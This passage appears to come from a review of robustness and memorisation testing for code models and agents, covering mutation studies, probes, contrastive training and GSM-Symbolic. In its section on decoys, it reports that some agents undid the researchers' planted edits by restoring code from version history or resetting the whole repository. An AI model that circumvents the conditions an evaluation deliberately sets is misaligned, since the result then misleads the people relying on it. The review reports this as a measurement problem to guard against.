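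The new tasks were also much harder for the model. The few it solved may have been those where the issue description nearly identifies the faulty line, so that little searching is needed whatever names the code uses. A fairer comparison would match old and new tasks by how often the model solves their unmodified versions.

The effort figures are more convincing because they draw on all 110 tasks. Rewriting increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% and its input by 255% on Verified, but by only 8% and 22% on the new tasks. If clumsy names or a faulty translation layer were the main obstacle, the increases on the two sets of tasks should have been closer.

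Testing on new tasks rules out memory of the particular fix, but if the repository is old, the model may still know its files and classes from training. Chen and colleagues report that effort rose more in long-established, widely used repositories, which suggests that knowing the project matters as well as knowing the answer. Comparing old and new tasks from the same repositories would help separate the two effects. If the model relies mainly on its knowledge of Django's files and classes, for example, renaming should hurt its performance on new Django bugs too.

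Question answering showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. On 144 questions about three repositories, the full rewrite lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.35 to 65.71, and renaming alone caused most of the loss. DeepSeek's score barely changed, from 72.97 to 72.42, but the model took 43% more actions.

### Smaller edits and many more runs

Mahmud and colleagues, whose 14 operators were described earlier, used far fewer tasks but repeated each one many times. They took 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. They tested four models in two scaffolds on both benchmarks, giving 16 configurations. In each configuration, an agent attempted every task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants. This came to 17,280 runs across all configurations.

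Each variant combined three operators chosen at random. The files that the gold patch changes were always eligible for mutation, and other files were included at random. The edits targeted a median of about 7% of the lines.

The reason for using 20 variants once each lies in the variance formula given earlier, (*K*σ² + ν)/*R*. With *N* variants and *K* runs on each, the total number of runs is *R* = *NK*, so the formula can also be written as

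σ²/*N* + ν/*R*.

The first term comes from which variants the researchers happened to draw, and only adding variants can reduce it. The second comes from the agent's randomness and depends only on the total number of runs. An extra run therefore reduces the second term equally whether it uses an old variant or a new one, but a new variant also reduces the first. Running each variant only once introduces no bias, because the expected result of a run is the agent's success probability on that variant.

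With one run per variant, the formula simplifies to μ(1 − μ)/*N*, where μ is the average success probability. For μ = 0.8 and 20 variants, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. The 20 runs on the original code have a similar error, so on a single task only a change of roughly 25 points or more can be distinguished from noise. Averaging over all the tasks makes smaller effects detectable.

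| Scaffold | Benchmark | Success on originals | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| OpenCode | Verified | 81.2% | 1.9 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| OpenCode | Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. Six of the drops were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on Pro.

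Mahmud and colleagues call the pattern a "jagged frontier" because no model was consistently the most robust. Qwen 3.6-27B, for instance, lost 0.2 points on Verified in mini-SWE-agent but 5.5 in OpenCode. This part of the result is less certain because the standard error of each mean can be around 2 points, so the rankings would change between configurations even if all the models were equally robust. A direct test of the differences between configurations would be better evidence than the changes in rank.

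They also report that the losses were concentrated in a few tasks. Three tasks account for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop, and success on one of them fell by 50 points. But only 14 of the 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold changed significantly, fewer than the 22 or so expected by chance at a 5% error rate. The size of the largest changes is stronger evidence of a real effect than the number of significant ones. Both the 50-point fall and a 55-point rise for MiniMax M2.5 on one task after mutation are hard to attribute to chance. Some variants may have made a task easier for a particular agent.

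Costs rose more consistently than failures. Among successful runs on Verified, mutation raised the cost of every configuration, by 4.0% to 22.9%, while the number of steps rose by at most 9.9%. Longer files probably explain part of the increase, since unrolled loops and dead code give the agent more text to read even if they don't confuse it. Opus in mini-SWE-agent took about 20% fewer steps on the mutated Verified tasks but wrote more than twice as much per step, so its total cost still rose by 4%.

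### Decoys, and agents that removed the edits

Two of the 14 operators plant decoys for an agent that searches by keyword. If an issue mentions `get_total`, one of them might add this method to an unrelated class:

```python
def get_total(self, *args, **kwargs):
    if False:
        return args[0]
```

One operator adds code that never runs. The other puts a string from the issue in a variable that nothing reads. In one run, Opus searched for a keyword, and several of these unused strings appeared in the results and misled it.

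A decoy mainly tests search. Neither people nor agents can read a whole repository, so both search for words from the bug report, and a decoy makes this reasonable method less efficient. It tests understanding only after the agent opens it. An agent that sees `if False` and moves on has lost a little time, while one that repairs the dead method has misread the code. A pass rate records only success or failure, so these two behaviors need separate counts.

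The existing runs could show how much the decoys contribute to the drop in success. Each variant uses three operators drawn from 14, so about 40% of variants should include at least one of the two decoy operators, if the issue contains suitable keywords. If most of the lost successes come from those variants, the study is better evidence of how agents search than of how they read code.

Some agents noticed the mutations and undid them. In one run, MiniMax found in the project's version history that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version before starting its repair. Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys because agents had often reset the whole repository when there were too many. A run after a reset measures performance on the original code, so resets make mutation look less harmful than it is. Deleting the version history would prevent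 agents from using it to undo the mutations. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) deleted it in *SWE Atlas* to stop agents from looking up later changes.

Other agents left the mutations in place but reacted to them. Opus simplified some of the odd code in its patch, adding changes that could go wrong. Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail, wrongly blamed a string that an operator had split in two, and submitted its incorrect patch. These cases come from a manual reading of 20 runs, most chosen because something unusual had happened, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

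### Why one study found larger losses

The two studies differ in almost everything except the purpose of the test.

| | Chen and colleagues | Mahmud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Names changed | Files, modules, classes, functions | Some local variables |
| Other edits | Issue text, order, code near the bug | Control flow, dead code, decoys, split strings |
| Extent | The project's own names throughout | About 7% of lines |
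| Tasks | 500, or 300 for Gemini | 54 that Opus 4.5 had solved |
| Success on originals | 45–73% | 76–89% on average |
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen 3.6-27B |
| Loss | 6.0–14.4 points | Up to 6.7 points |

The studies report similar results for their most similar edits. Reordering definitions and rewriting local code lowered the scores of SchrodingerRepo's agents by 0.8 to 3.4 points, close to the average drops of 1.3 to 3.7 points that Mahmud and colleagues measured. The large losses appear only when the names of files, classes and functions change. Agents use those names to decide where to look, whereas they see a local variable only after opening the right function. The results in *A Jagged Frontier* are therefore consistent with the larger losses, because its operators don't change those names.

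*RepoMirage* (2026) fits this account. It applies three kinds of perturbation that change how a repository exposes the information a task needs, and leading agents succeeded substantially less often under them.

The models and tasks may matter too. Mahmud and colleagues' tasks were easier for their agents, which left more room to recover from a bad start. Neither study varied how much code it changed, for example by renaming 10%, 50% and then all of a project's classes, so the effect of the kind of edit can't be fully separated from the effect of the amount. Running the same models on the same tasks with both sets of operators would settle most of these questions.

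Memorised fixes probably don't explain the smaller losses. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in Verified, yet the average drops on Pro were, if anything, larger. However, OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Choosing tasks that Opus had already solved would have excluded the impossible ones but not all the confusing ones. One of the 26 tasks prohibited changes to any tests but required a change that broke one. Three models got stuck in loops on it, which adds variation that has little to do with mutation.

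### Other ways to look for memorisation

If agents reproduce memorised fixes, their patches should closely match the originals. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark with newly written task descriptions. They compared the lines that successful agents added with those in the reference solution, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared lines by the total number of distinct lines across both patches. The average was only 0.08 to 0.11 when the task was to write tests, but when it was to reorganise existing code, the average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4.

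For two patches of equal length, an index of 0.51 means that they share about two-thirds of their lines, and 0.35 means about half. Raghavendra and colleagues understate this overlap when they take the scores to mean that agents share a third to a half of their added lines with the reference. Reorganising code involves moving existing lines, though, so even independent solutions should overlap a good deal. The researchers found no clear sign of word-for-word recall, and they acknowledge that their check can't rule out contamination. It also can't detect an agent that remembers which file to open and then writes its own repair. SchrodingerRepo's renaming would disrupt that kind of memory.

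Renaming can also measure memorisation directly. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks. For tasks that start from code, they gave random names to more variables at each of five steps and recorded the largest drop in quality between consecutive steps. For tasks that start from a description, they used paraphrases. They expected quality to fall suddenly where a model had memorised the material and gradually where it had learned something general.

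Two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of leakage scored low. Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, scored 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other repair benchmarks. CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws, stayed below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from this material. But they point out that a high score can reflect a gap in knowledge, and that seeing the same code many times in training might make a model's memory of it tolerant of small changes. Both high and low scores are therefore compatible with memorisation. A low score on a yes-or-no task, such as finding security flaws, could also come from a model that always gives the same answer.

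Taking the largest of five changes also raises the scores of models that answer inconsistently. Suppose a model is right half the time at every step, whatever the names, and gives three independent answers per step. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the expected largest fall is about 0.5, even though renaming has no effect. Comparing benchmarks with material known to be in a model's training data, and with material known to be absent from it, would make the scores easier to interpret.

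Another approach changes the correct answer, so that a memorised one becomes wrong. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, Li, Su and Lyu (2026) hid the expected value in a project's tests, such as the 5 in `assert len(cache) == 5`, and asked agents to work it out from the repository. They then had a language model rewrite each test with new names, structure and input data, and ran the rewritten test to get the new answer. An agent using DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus was 73.15% accurate on the original tests and 60.96% accurate on the rewritten ones.

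The inputs changed as well as the names, so the mutants don't preserve meaning, and some of the new calculations may be harder. Li and colleagues also report a memorisation rate of 10.71%, which they define as the share of answers that were right on the original and wrong on the mutant. This figure can't be correct for the same set of questions, because accuracy fell by 12.19 points and the fall can't exceed the share of answers that went from right to wrong. Even a consistent figure would include answers that changed because the question became harder or by chance.

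Memorisation can also be tested without rewriting code, by comparing questions from before and after a model's training cutoff. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) does this with questions about repositories and attributes much of the models' success to memorised answers from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Some responses matched the accepted answers almost word for word. Accuracy also fell substantially when the prompt told models to ignore what they already knew, but this is weaker evidence because the instruction may also discourage models from using general programming knowledge.

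## Evidence from inside models and from training on mutants

The experiments so far judged models by their answers or patches. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, or train it on mutants and see whether its failures disappear. Both kinds of evidence require the same caution as test scores, because a model that relies on surface features can produce them too.

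### Probing a model's activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the activations, without changing the model. To test whether the activations record that `sum_even` adds up even numbers and not odd ones, a researcher would collect activations for many functions of both kinds, train the probe on some of the functions and test it on the rest.

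A representation of a property survives a rewrite if a probe trained on original programs still gives the right answer for their meaning-preserving mutants. The activations don't have to stay the same. Suppose a model had only two activations per program, one recording what the loop adds up and the other depending on the variable names:

| Version of `sum_even` | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
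| Original | 1 | 3 |
| `total` renamed | 1 | −2 |
| `==` replaced with `!=` | −1 | 3 |

A probe that reads the first number classifies all three versions correctly. But the renamed version is 5 units from the original and the faulty version is only 2, so distance alone would suggest that the model had missed the change in behaviour.

### Predicting a hidden operator

Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, tested models without a separate probe. CodeBERT and its relative GraphCodeBERT learn by filling in hidden tokens, so the researchers hid a comparison operator in Java code and asked for it back. They did this before and after swapping the branches of an `if` statement:

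```java
if (a == b) { return true; } else { return false; }
if (a != b) { return false; } else { return true; }
```

Both lines contain nearly the same tokens, but the hidden operator is `==` in the first and `!=` in the second. A model that always gives the same answer gets one wrong. A second edit swapped the operands, turning `a > b` into `b < a`. The table shows the share of operators that each model predicted correctly. RoBERTa, trained on English text, is a baseline.

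| Edit and model | Original | Rewritten | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches, RoBERTa | 48.1% | 29.0% | 1.9% |
| Branches, CodeBERT | 84.6% | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| Branches, GraphCodeBERT | 88.0% | 68.3% | 65.2% |
| Operands, RoBERTa | 52.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| Operands, CodeBERT | 93.5% | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| Operands, GraphCodeBERT | 95.3% | 92.1% | 90.7% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the code models learned what programs compute, not just superficial features of the text. The results rule out the simplest alternative, that the models guessed operators by their frequency, because such guessing never got more than 38% right in 1,000 simulations. Meaningless variable names also made little difference, and with them GraphCodeBERT got both versions right for 64.6% of the branch swaps.

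The breakdown by operator is less favourable. After the branch swap, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy fell from 96% to 80% where the answer was `==` or `!=`, but from 58% to 23% where it was `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=`. Some of those errors are excusable, because the surrounding code doesn't always show what should happen when two values are equal. The operand swap is also an easier test than it looks, because about five in six of the comparisons use `==` or `!=`, which stay the same when the operands change places. For the others, accuracy fell from 84% to 59%.

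Much of the success could come from learning which operator usually comes before which kind of code. Java programmers often write `if (x != null)` before code that uses `x`, and `if (x == null)` before an early return, so a model that had learned this association could get both versions right without comparing the branches. GraphCodeBERT still got 62% of the swapped versions right when it was given only the next 50 tokens. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this result favourably because a human reader would look there too, but the learned association would explain it equally well.

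They also compared the activations for each original program with those for two branch-swapped versions, one with the operator flipped to preserve behavior and one with the operator unchanged. The second version has fewer edits but behaves differently. On average, the equivalent version was closer to the original, by 28% for CodeBERT and 16% for GraphCodeBERT, which is the opposite of what textual similarity would predict. But the faulty version is often strange code, for example creating an object only if it already exists, and that strangeness may account for the extra distance. Faulty versions that look ordinary would be a better control.

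### A probe for correct code

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested whether activations reveal if a program is correct. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their more reliable kind of probe subtracts the average activations for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones:

*v* = *ā*(correct) − *ā*(incorrect).

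The probe gives a new program with activations *h* the score *h*·*v*/|*v*|, which is the component of *h* in the direction *v*. It then picks the highest-scoring of four candidate programs for a task, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The probes' accuracy depended heavily on their training data. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use external libraries, probes trained on other tasks from the same benchmark picked the right program 52% of the time on average. The figure was 35% for probes trained on a different set of Python exercises and 22% for probes trained on computer-generated tasks.

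Correct and incorrect programs usually also differ in style, so a probe may pick up the style. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore applied 20 mutation operators to correct programs and kept only the mutants that failed the tests. They then had a language model rewrite the mutants without changing how they failed, and added the rewrites to the probe's training data. The table compares the resulting probes with probes trained on complete failed attempts by language models.

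| Incorrect programs in training | BigCodeBench, held-out mutants | BigCodeBench, one of four | HumanEval, held-out mutants | HumanEval, one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Not tested | 56.7% | Not tested | 52.8% |
| Mutants | 83.3% | 19.6% | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| Mutants and rewrites | 81.7% | 19.0% | 71.1% | 48.5% |

On BigCodeBench, the probe trained on mutants could tell a solution from its mutant but did worse than guessing when choosing among independent attempts. The choice of layer was part of the problem, and choosing it with the benchmark's own tasks raised the probe's score from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. The probe may partly detect odd-looking code, since a mutated line often looks odd while a language model's failed attempt can look ordinary.

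Adding the rewrites changed little, and Ribeiro and colleagues infer that the probe does not seem to depend on surface features. They did not compare the probe's scores for the same program before and after rewriting, so this does not directly test whether the representation survives a rewrite. They also rewrote only incorrect programs, so the rewriting model's style could have become a sign of an error. A direct test would train the probe on unrewritten programs, then use it to score rewritten versions of both correct and incorrect programs.

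### Information that a model may not use

Even a probe that was right about every mutant would show only that the activations contain the information. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes scored highly on properties that the model did not use. If `sum_even` is renamed `sum_odd`, the activations might record that the loop adds even numbers while the model still bases its answer on the name.

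Testing whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires intervening on the model's activations. A researcher could shift the activations from "even" towards "odd" along the probe's direction and check whether the predicted output for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` changes from 6 to 4. Random shifts of the same size would show whether any disturbance has that effect. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be in another layer or at another token. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, averaging over the program's tokens worked better than reading only the last token on BigCodeBench, but worse on HumanEval.

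### Training on one edit and testing on another

Training a model on mutants is the obvious way to fix its failures on them. Hort and colleagues instead tried combining a detector's answers on several mutants, which did not help. If training removes the failures, the model may have learned to judge what programs do, or only to ignore those particular edits. Training on some mutation operators and testing on others can distinguish these explanations.

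Risse and Böhme did this with six vulnerability detectors and two datasets, CodeXGLUE and VulDeePecker. Their ten operators include renaming parameters, adding comments and adding code that never runs. They trained each detector on functions altered by one operator, then tested it on functions altered by the same operator or a different one. The table shows the average change relative to a detector trained and tested on unaltered functions.

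| Training functions | Test functions | Accuracy, CodeXGLUE | F1, VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Altered | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Altered | Altered by the same operator | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Altered | Altered by a different operator | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Training the detectors on code mutated with the same operator as the test code restored 69.0% of the lost performance on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, but training with a different operator restored none on average. Risse and Böhme conclude that the detectors overfit to the edits in their training data.

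They also report that the F1 loss was 30.2% and 77.5% larger after training on mutants from a different operator than after training without mutants. The second figure is the average of each detector's percentage increase, so detectors that had lost very little count as much as the rest. The average F1 loss grew by 37%, and two of the six detectors did slightly better on VulDeePecker. On CodeXGLUE, all six did worse, though by less than a point on average.

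Training on one operator seems to have left the detectors' sensitivity to the others largely unchanged. When Risse and Böhme compared each retrained detector's scores with its own score on unaltered functions, the other operators did about as much damage as before. The extra loss therefore probably has another cause. Their algorithm replaces the original functions in the training data with altered ones, which can lower accuracy on all other code.

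Training on a mixture of operators worked better. Detectors trained on a random mix of nine operators and tested on the tenth recovered part of the lost performance, though less than detectors trained on the tested operator. Several of the operators add comments, so the tenth sometimes resembled one used in training. Holding out every operator that adds or changes comments would show whether the benefit extends to a different kind of operator.

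Risse and Böhme also tried edits that change the correct answer. They collected 26,200 C functions, half vulnerable and half the repaired versions. Detectors with ordinary training averaged 43.4% accuracy on these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on such pairs raised the average to 59.8%, but the retrained detectors then scored only 55.9% on the ordinary test set, where always answering "not vulnerable" would score about 54%. Wrong labels limit all these scores. Risse and Böhme hand-checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found that only 68 were clearly vulnerable.

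### Learning that two programs are equivalent

Contrastive training uses mutants more directly, adjusting a model so that equivalent programs get similar activations and other programs get different ones. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Jain and colleagues' ContraCode uses a compiler to generate variants of a program and trains a network to distinguish them from non-equivalent programs. The clone detector C4, whose scores barely changed under mutation, was also trained contrastively.

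NatGen, by Chakraborty and colleagues, applies six kinds of rewrite that make code look unnatural and trains a model to restore the original, so the model has to detect a rewrite to undo it. Some of the training pairs may not be equivalent, since none of NatGen's rewrite operators passed Hort and colleagues' audit.

In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well contrastive training carries over to new combinations of edits. They further trained four small models on Java and Python functions, each altered by one of six operators, such as renaming, exchanging loops or swapping branches. They then applied all six to contest programs, wherever the language allowed, and had the models find other solutions to the same problem. The table shows CodeBERT's scores out of 100.

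| Test programs | Before, original | Before, rewritten | After, original | After, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 77.3 | 51.2 | 82.4 | 59.3 |
| Python | 83.7 | 62.2 | 85.6 | 70.6 |
| C++ | 56.2 | 25.6 | 57.8 | 31.4 |
| C and C++ (POJ104) | 85.5 | 56.0 | 88.8 | 62.0 |

All four models improved on all four sets of rewritten programs. They improved even on C and C++, although the further training included no programs in those languages. But the median gain recovered only 29.6% of the original loss, and only 8.7% on a second task, classifying programs by problem. Training on each operator separately evidently did not fully prepare the models for the combination, so He and colleagues claim robustness only to this family of edits.

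They call the contrastive objective the main source of the improvement. When they removed it and trained CodeBERT only to fill in hidden tokens in original and rewritten code, the model still achieved 61% of the full gain on rewritten Java programs and 73% on Python, but only 26% on POJ104. Much of the benefit for Java and Python may therefore come from seeing the rewrites or from more training on code. Each result comes from a single training run.

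The non-equivalent programs in this training were other functions from the same batch, usually on unrelated topics. A model can separate those by topic without distinguishing `==` from `!=`. This training could even encourage the excessive invariance described earlier, and the tests would not reveal it because they contain no meaning-changing mutants. Using such mutants as the non-equivalent examples would make the training more demanding.

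Other systems remove irrelevant text before it reaches the model. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) use program analysis in *LLMxCPG* to extract only the code relevant to a possible vulnerability, which shortens the input by 68% to 91%. They report that detection stays robust under various rewrites. This is useful in practice, but some of the robustness may come from the analysis tool rather than the model, much as a correct output can come from a Python interpreter.

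### How new is an "unseen" edit?

In *NeuroFlake*, Hoque and Ahmed (2026) trained a model to classify flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Only 280 of the 8,574 Java tests in their dataset are flaky, and these fall into five categories. The model combines GraphCodeBERT with a list of telltale words such as `sleep`, which often appears in tests that fail because of timing. An earlier classifier, FlakyLens, lost 18.4 points of F1 when researchers added dead code and 11.0 when they renamed variables.

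Hoque and Ahmed added renamed variables, dead code and misleading comments to the training data, then tested the model on edits they describe as unseen. F1 fell by an average of 4.3 points after renaming, 6.6 after adding dead code and 8.1 after both. The dead-code figure should be 5.6, because the table's average treats a 3.05-point rise in one category as a fall. All three averages include the non-flaky tests, where F1 stays near 100%. For the five flaky categories alone, F1 fell by an average of 9.7 points after both edits.

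The training also lowered F1 on unaltered tests from 69.3% to 64.8%. Hoque and Ahmed don't report how the model without this training handles the edited tests, so the results don't show how much of the robustness came from the training.

The "unseen" edits were also close to the training edits. In their example, the model trains on the first line and is tested on the second:

```java
if (false) { Thread.sleep(100); }
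while (false) { Thread.sleep(100); }
```

A model could pass the test by learning to ignore any block whose condition is the literal `false`. A harder test would use a less obvious condition that is always false, such as `n * n < 0` for a small integer `n`, or put `Thread.sleep` in a method that nothing calls.

### When the operators are public

Once a mutation operator is public, developers can train models on it, so passing a test built from it becomes weaker evidence that a model relies on meaning. NatGen's rewrites began as training material, but *ConceptCoder* (2026) uses NatGen's tool to test vulnerability detectors by changing variable names and inserting dead code. *SemRep* (2026) trains a model explicitly on meaning-preserving transformations before testing it against such edits. A review of the field, *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), warns that relying on a few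 lightweight edits may leave deeper weaknesses undetected.

Random combinations make a test harder to anticipate. Fourteen operators yield 364 sets of three, before counting the places where each edit could go. Combinations can also expose weaknesses that single edits miss. *EditLord* (2025) reports that individual transformations rarely changed a model's output much, so its robustness test applies each one as widely as possible and combines them all. But He and colleagues' results show only that robustness extends partly to new combinations of familiar edits, and they provide little evidence about unfamiliar edits.

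New operators serve the same purpose as held-out tasks. Researchers can write them after a model's release or keep them private, and language models can now propose them with little effort, as in *Auto-SPT*. Each new operator still needs checking, and a model may fail on an exotic one only because the transformed code looks unusual.

Comparing the same model before and after training on mutants helps with this problem. If the loss falls on the operators used in training but not on new ones that were equally hard for the model before training, the model has probably learned only the training operators. If the loss falls about equally on both, and the model still detects meaning-changing mutants made with new operators, the improvement is better evidence that the model attends to behaviour. Risse and Böhme, He and colleagues, and Hoque and Ahmed all trained models far smaller than today's leading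 language models, so their results don't show whether larger models trained on many more kinds of rewrite would generalise better.

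## Whether the same reasoning works for other learned systems

A changed answer to a rewritten program is informative because the rules of the programming language determine whether the rewrite changes what the program does. Researchers have applied the same idea to models that solve word problems, follow written instructions, steer cars or grade other models' work. Each test relies on a metamorphic relation, meaning an expected relation between the answers to the original and altered inputs, but outside code it is often harder to establish that this relation holds.

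### What has to carry over

Five conditions allow a tester to infer from a changed answer that a model relies on surface form:

- a definition of sameness that does not depend on the model
- a way to check sameness
- matching edits that should change the answer, as in the two-sided test
- edits that occur in real inputs
- a control for memorised originals

Checking whether a change preserves meaning is unusually easy for code, because a tester can run both programs and compare the results. This check isn't available for English text or photographs, which can't be run.

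### Mathematics problems with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates. Each template had blanks for names, objects and numbers, and a formula that calculated the right answer for any choice of numbers. The paper filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

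They also made a version with an extra clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
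|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not reasoning logically but imitating solution steps from their training data. The three kinds of edit support this to different degrees. Changing names leaves the answer the same, and accuracy stayed much closer to its original level when only names changed. Changing numbers changes the answer and preserves only the method of solution. The template supplies the new answer, but the new question may not be equally hard.

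Some of the new questions were probably harder. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) measured how often two small models make mistakes in addition and applied the results to this template. It estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's sums right 86.6% of the time with numbers near the originals, and 82.1% of the time with the template's larger numbers. This 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model lost across all the templates, though other templates may differ less from their originals.

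For 21 of the 25 models, the difference in performance on the new questions was not statistically significant. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better.

Two of those four results may come from errors in the published table. The table lists the same average and spread on the new questions (25.6, plus or minus 3.25) for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b also has the same entry as its instruction-tuned version. Copying errors would explain both Gemma-7b's apparent loss of 24 points and Llama3-8b's apparent gain of 14.

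Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. They compared each original question with variants from the same template, which reduces the noise from differences in difficulty between templates. Eight models showed a significant effect, where chance would produce about one. Gemma-7b was not one of the eight. After a correction for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant for four of them. This doesn't prove that larger numbers caused the whole loss, because the correction also makes the estimate less precise. But for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learnt from the training data.

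Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They hold that an ideal reasoner that has understood a question should not solve some versions of it and fail others. A person who understands the method but sometimes makes mistakes in addition would also fail this demanding standard.

Adding irrelevant clauses significantly lowered the accuracy of all 25 models, so the statistical criticism does not apply to that result, but the clauses may not all have been irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never released, so the paper used new ones generated by Opus, and GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant. On the questions with those 117 clauses, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2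 points, and none of the drops was significant. Without this filtering, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024.

This filter may have removed too much. It rejected the clause "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" as ambiguous, but many readers would ignore last month's price. A language model that is often misled by distracting clauses may also be more likely to call them ambiguous, in which case filtering would remove the questions that models get wrong. Human raters who had not seen the models' answers would be a better check. A sample of 117 questions is also too small to rule out a loss of a few points.

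The reasoning used for code therefore applies fully to changes of name, provided the name doesn't affect the problem. It applies partly to changes of number, if the new numbers are as easy to work with as the old ones, and to added clauses, if people agree the clauses are irrelevant. GSM-Symbolic is now mainly of historical interest, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats school-level problems of this kind as saturated.

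### Reworded instructions for writing code

When a model writes code from a description, tests can check the code but not whether a reworded description still specifies the same task.

In *SPARK*, Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword programming tasks in 14 ways, such as changing active sentences to passive, renaming the requested function or turning a statement into a question. Three of the researchers rated 500 of the 12,586 results. They judged 96.4% of these equivalent to the originals, but only 79.6% of the statements turned into questions. Some of those questions replaced clear requirements and left the details to the model.

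These error rates limit what a lower score can show. If 3.6% of the rewordings change the meaning of the instruction, a model could lose up to 3.6 points by correctly following the reworded instructions. For statements turned into questions, it could lose about 20 points.

The true error rate may be higher, because the raters seem to have been generous about function names. One operator gives the function a misleading name, and the raters accepted every example they checked as equivalent. One renaming discussed in the study changed `left_jacobian` to `right_jacobian`. These are different matrices in the mathematics of rotations, so the renaming changes the request unless the rest of the description makes clear which one to compute.

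Many descriptions are also ambiguous. In another example, the model labelled a column `field` when given the original wording and `key` when given the reworded version, and the tests required `key`. Taherkhani and colleagues attribute the failure to an ambiguity in the description. When a description allows more than one answer, a changed answer doesn't show that the model misunderstood the task.

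SPARK was built to improve code rather than measure robustness. It collects solutions and tests from several wordings of a problem and picks the solution with the most agreement. An older method, CodeT, does the same with repeated answers to the original wording, so it is a useful baseline. With all 14 rewordings, SPARK beat the best alternative in three of nine combinations of model and benchmark, tied in two and did worse in four. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking more than once.

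Choosing the rewordings on a separate benchmark improved these results, but the reported maximum gain of 4.1 points is misleading. It is measured against CodeT in a case where CodeT did worse than a single answer to the original prompt. SPARK scored only 0.6 points higher than that single answer.

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, measured the effect of rewording more directly. They gave ten models tasks from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench with vaguer words (such as "arrange" for "sort"), typos, or one constraint removed. Removing a constraint can change the task. One edit deleted "distinct positive" from a problem about the smallest possible sum of some whole numbers. If negative numbers are allowed, no smallest sum exists, but the tests still required the original answer.

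| Edit | HumanEval, average change | HumanEval, gains per loss | LiveCodeBench, average change | LiveCodeBench, gains per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 points | 0.40 | −0.2 points | 0.99 |
| One constraint removed | −11.8 points | 0.20 | −0.9 points | 0.89 |

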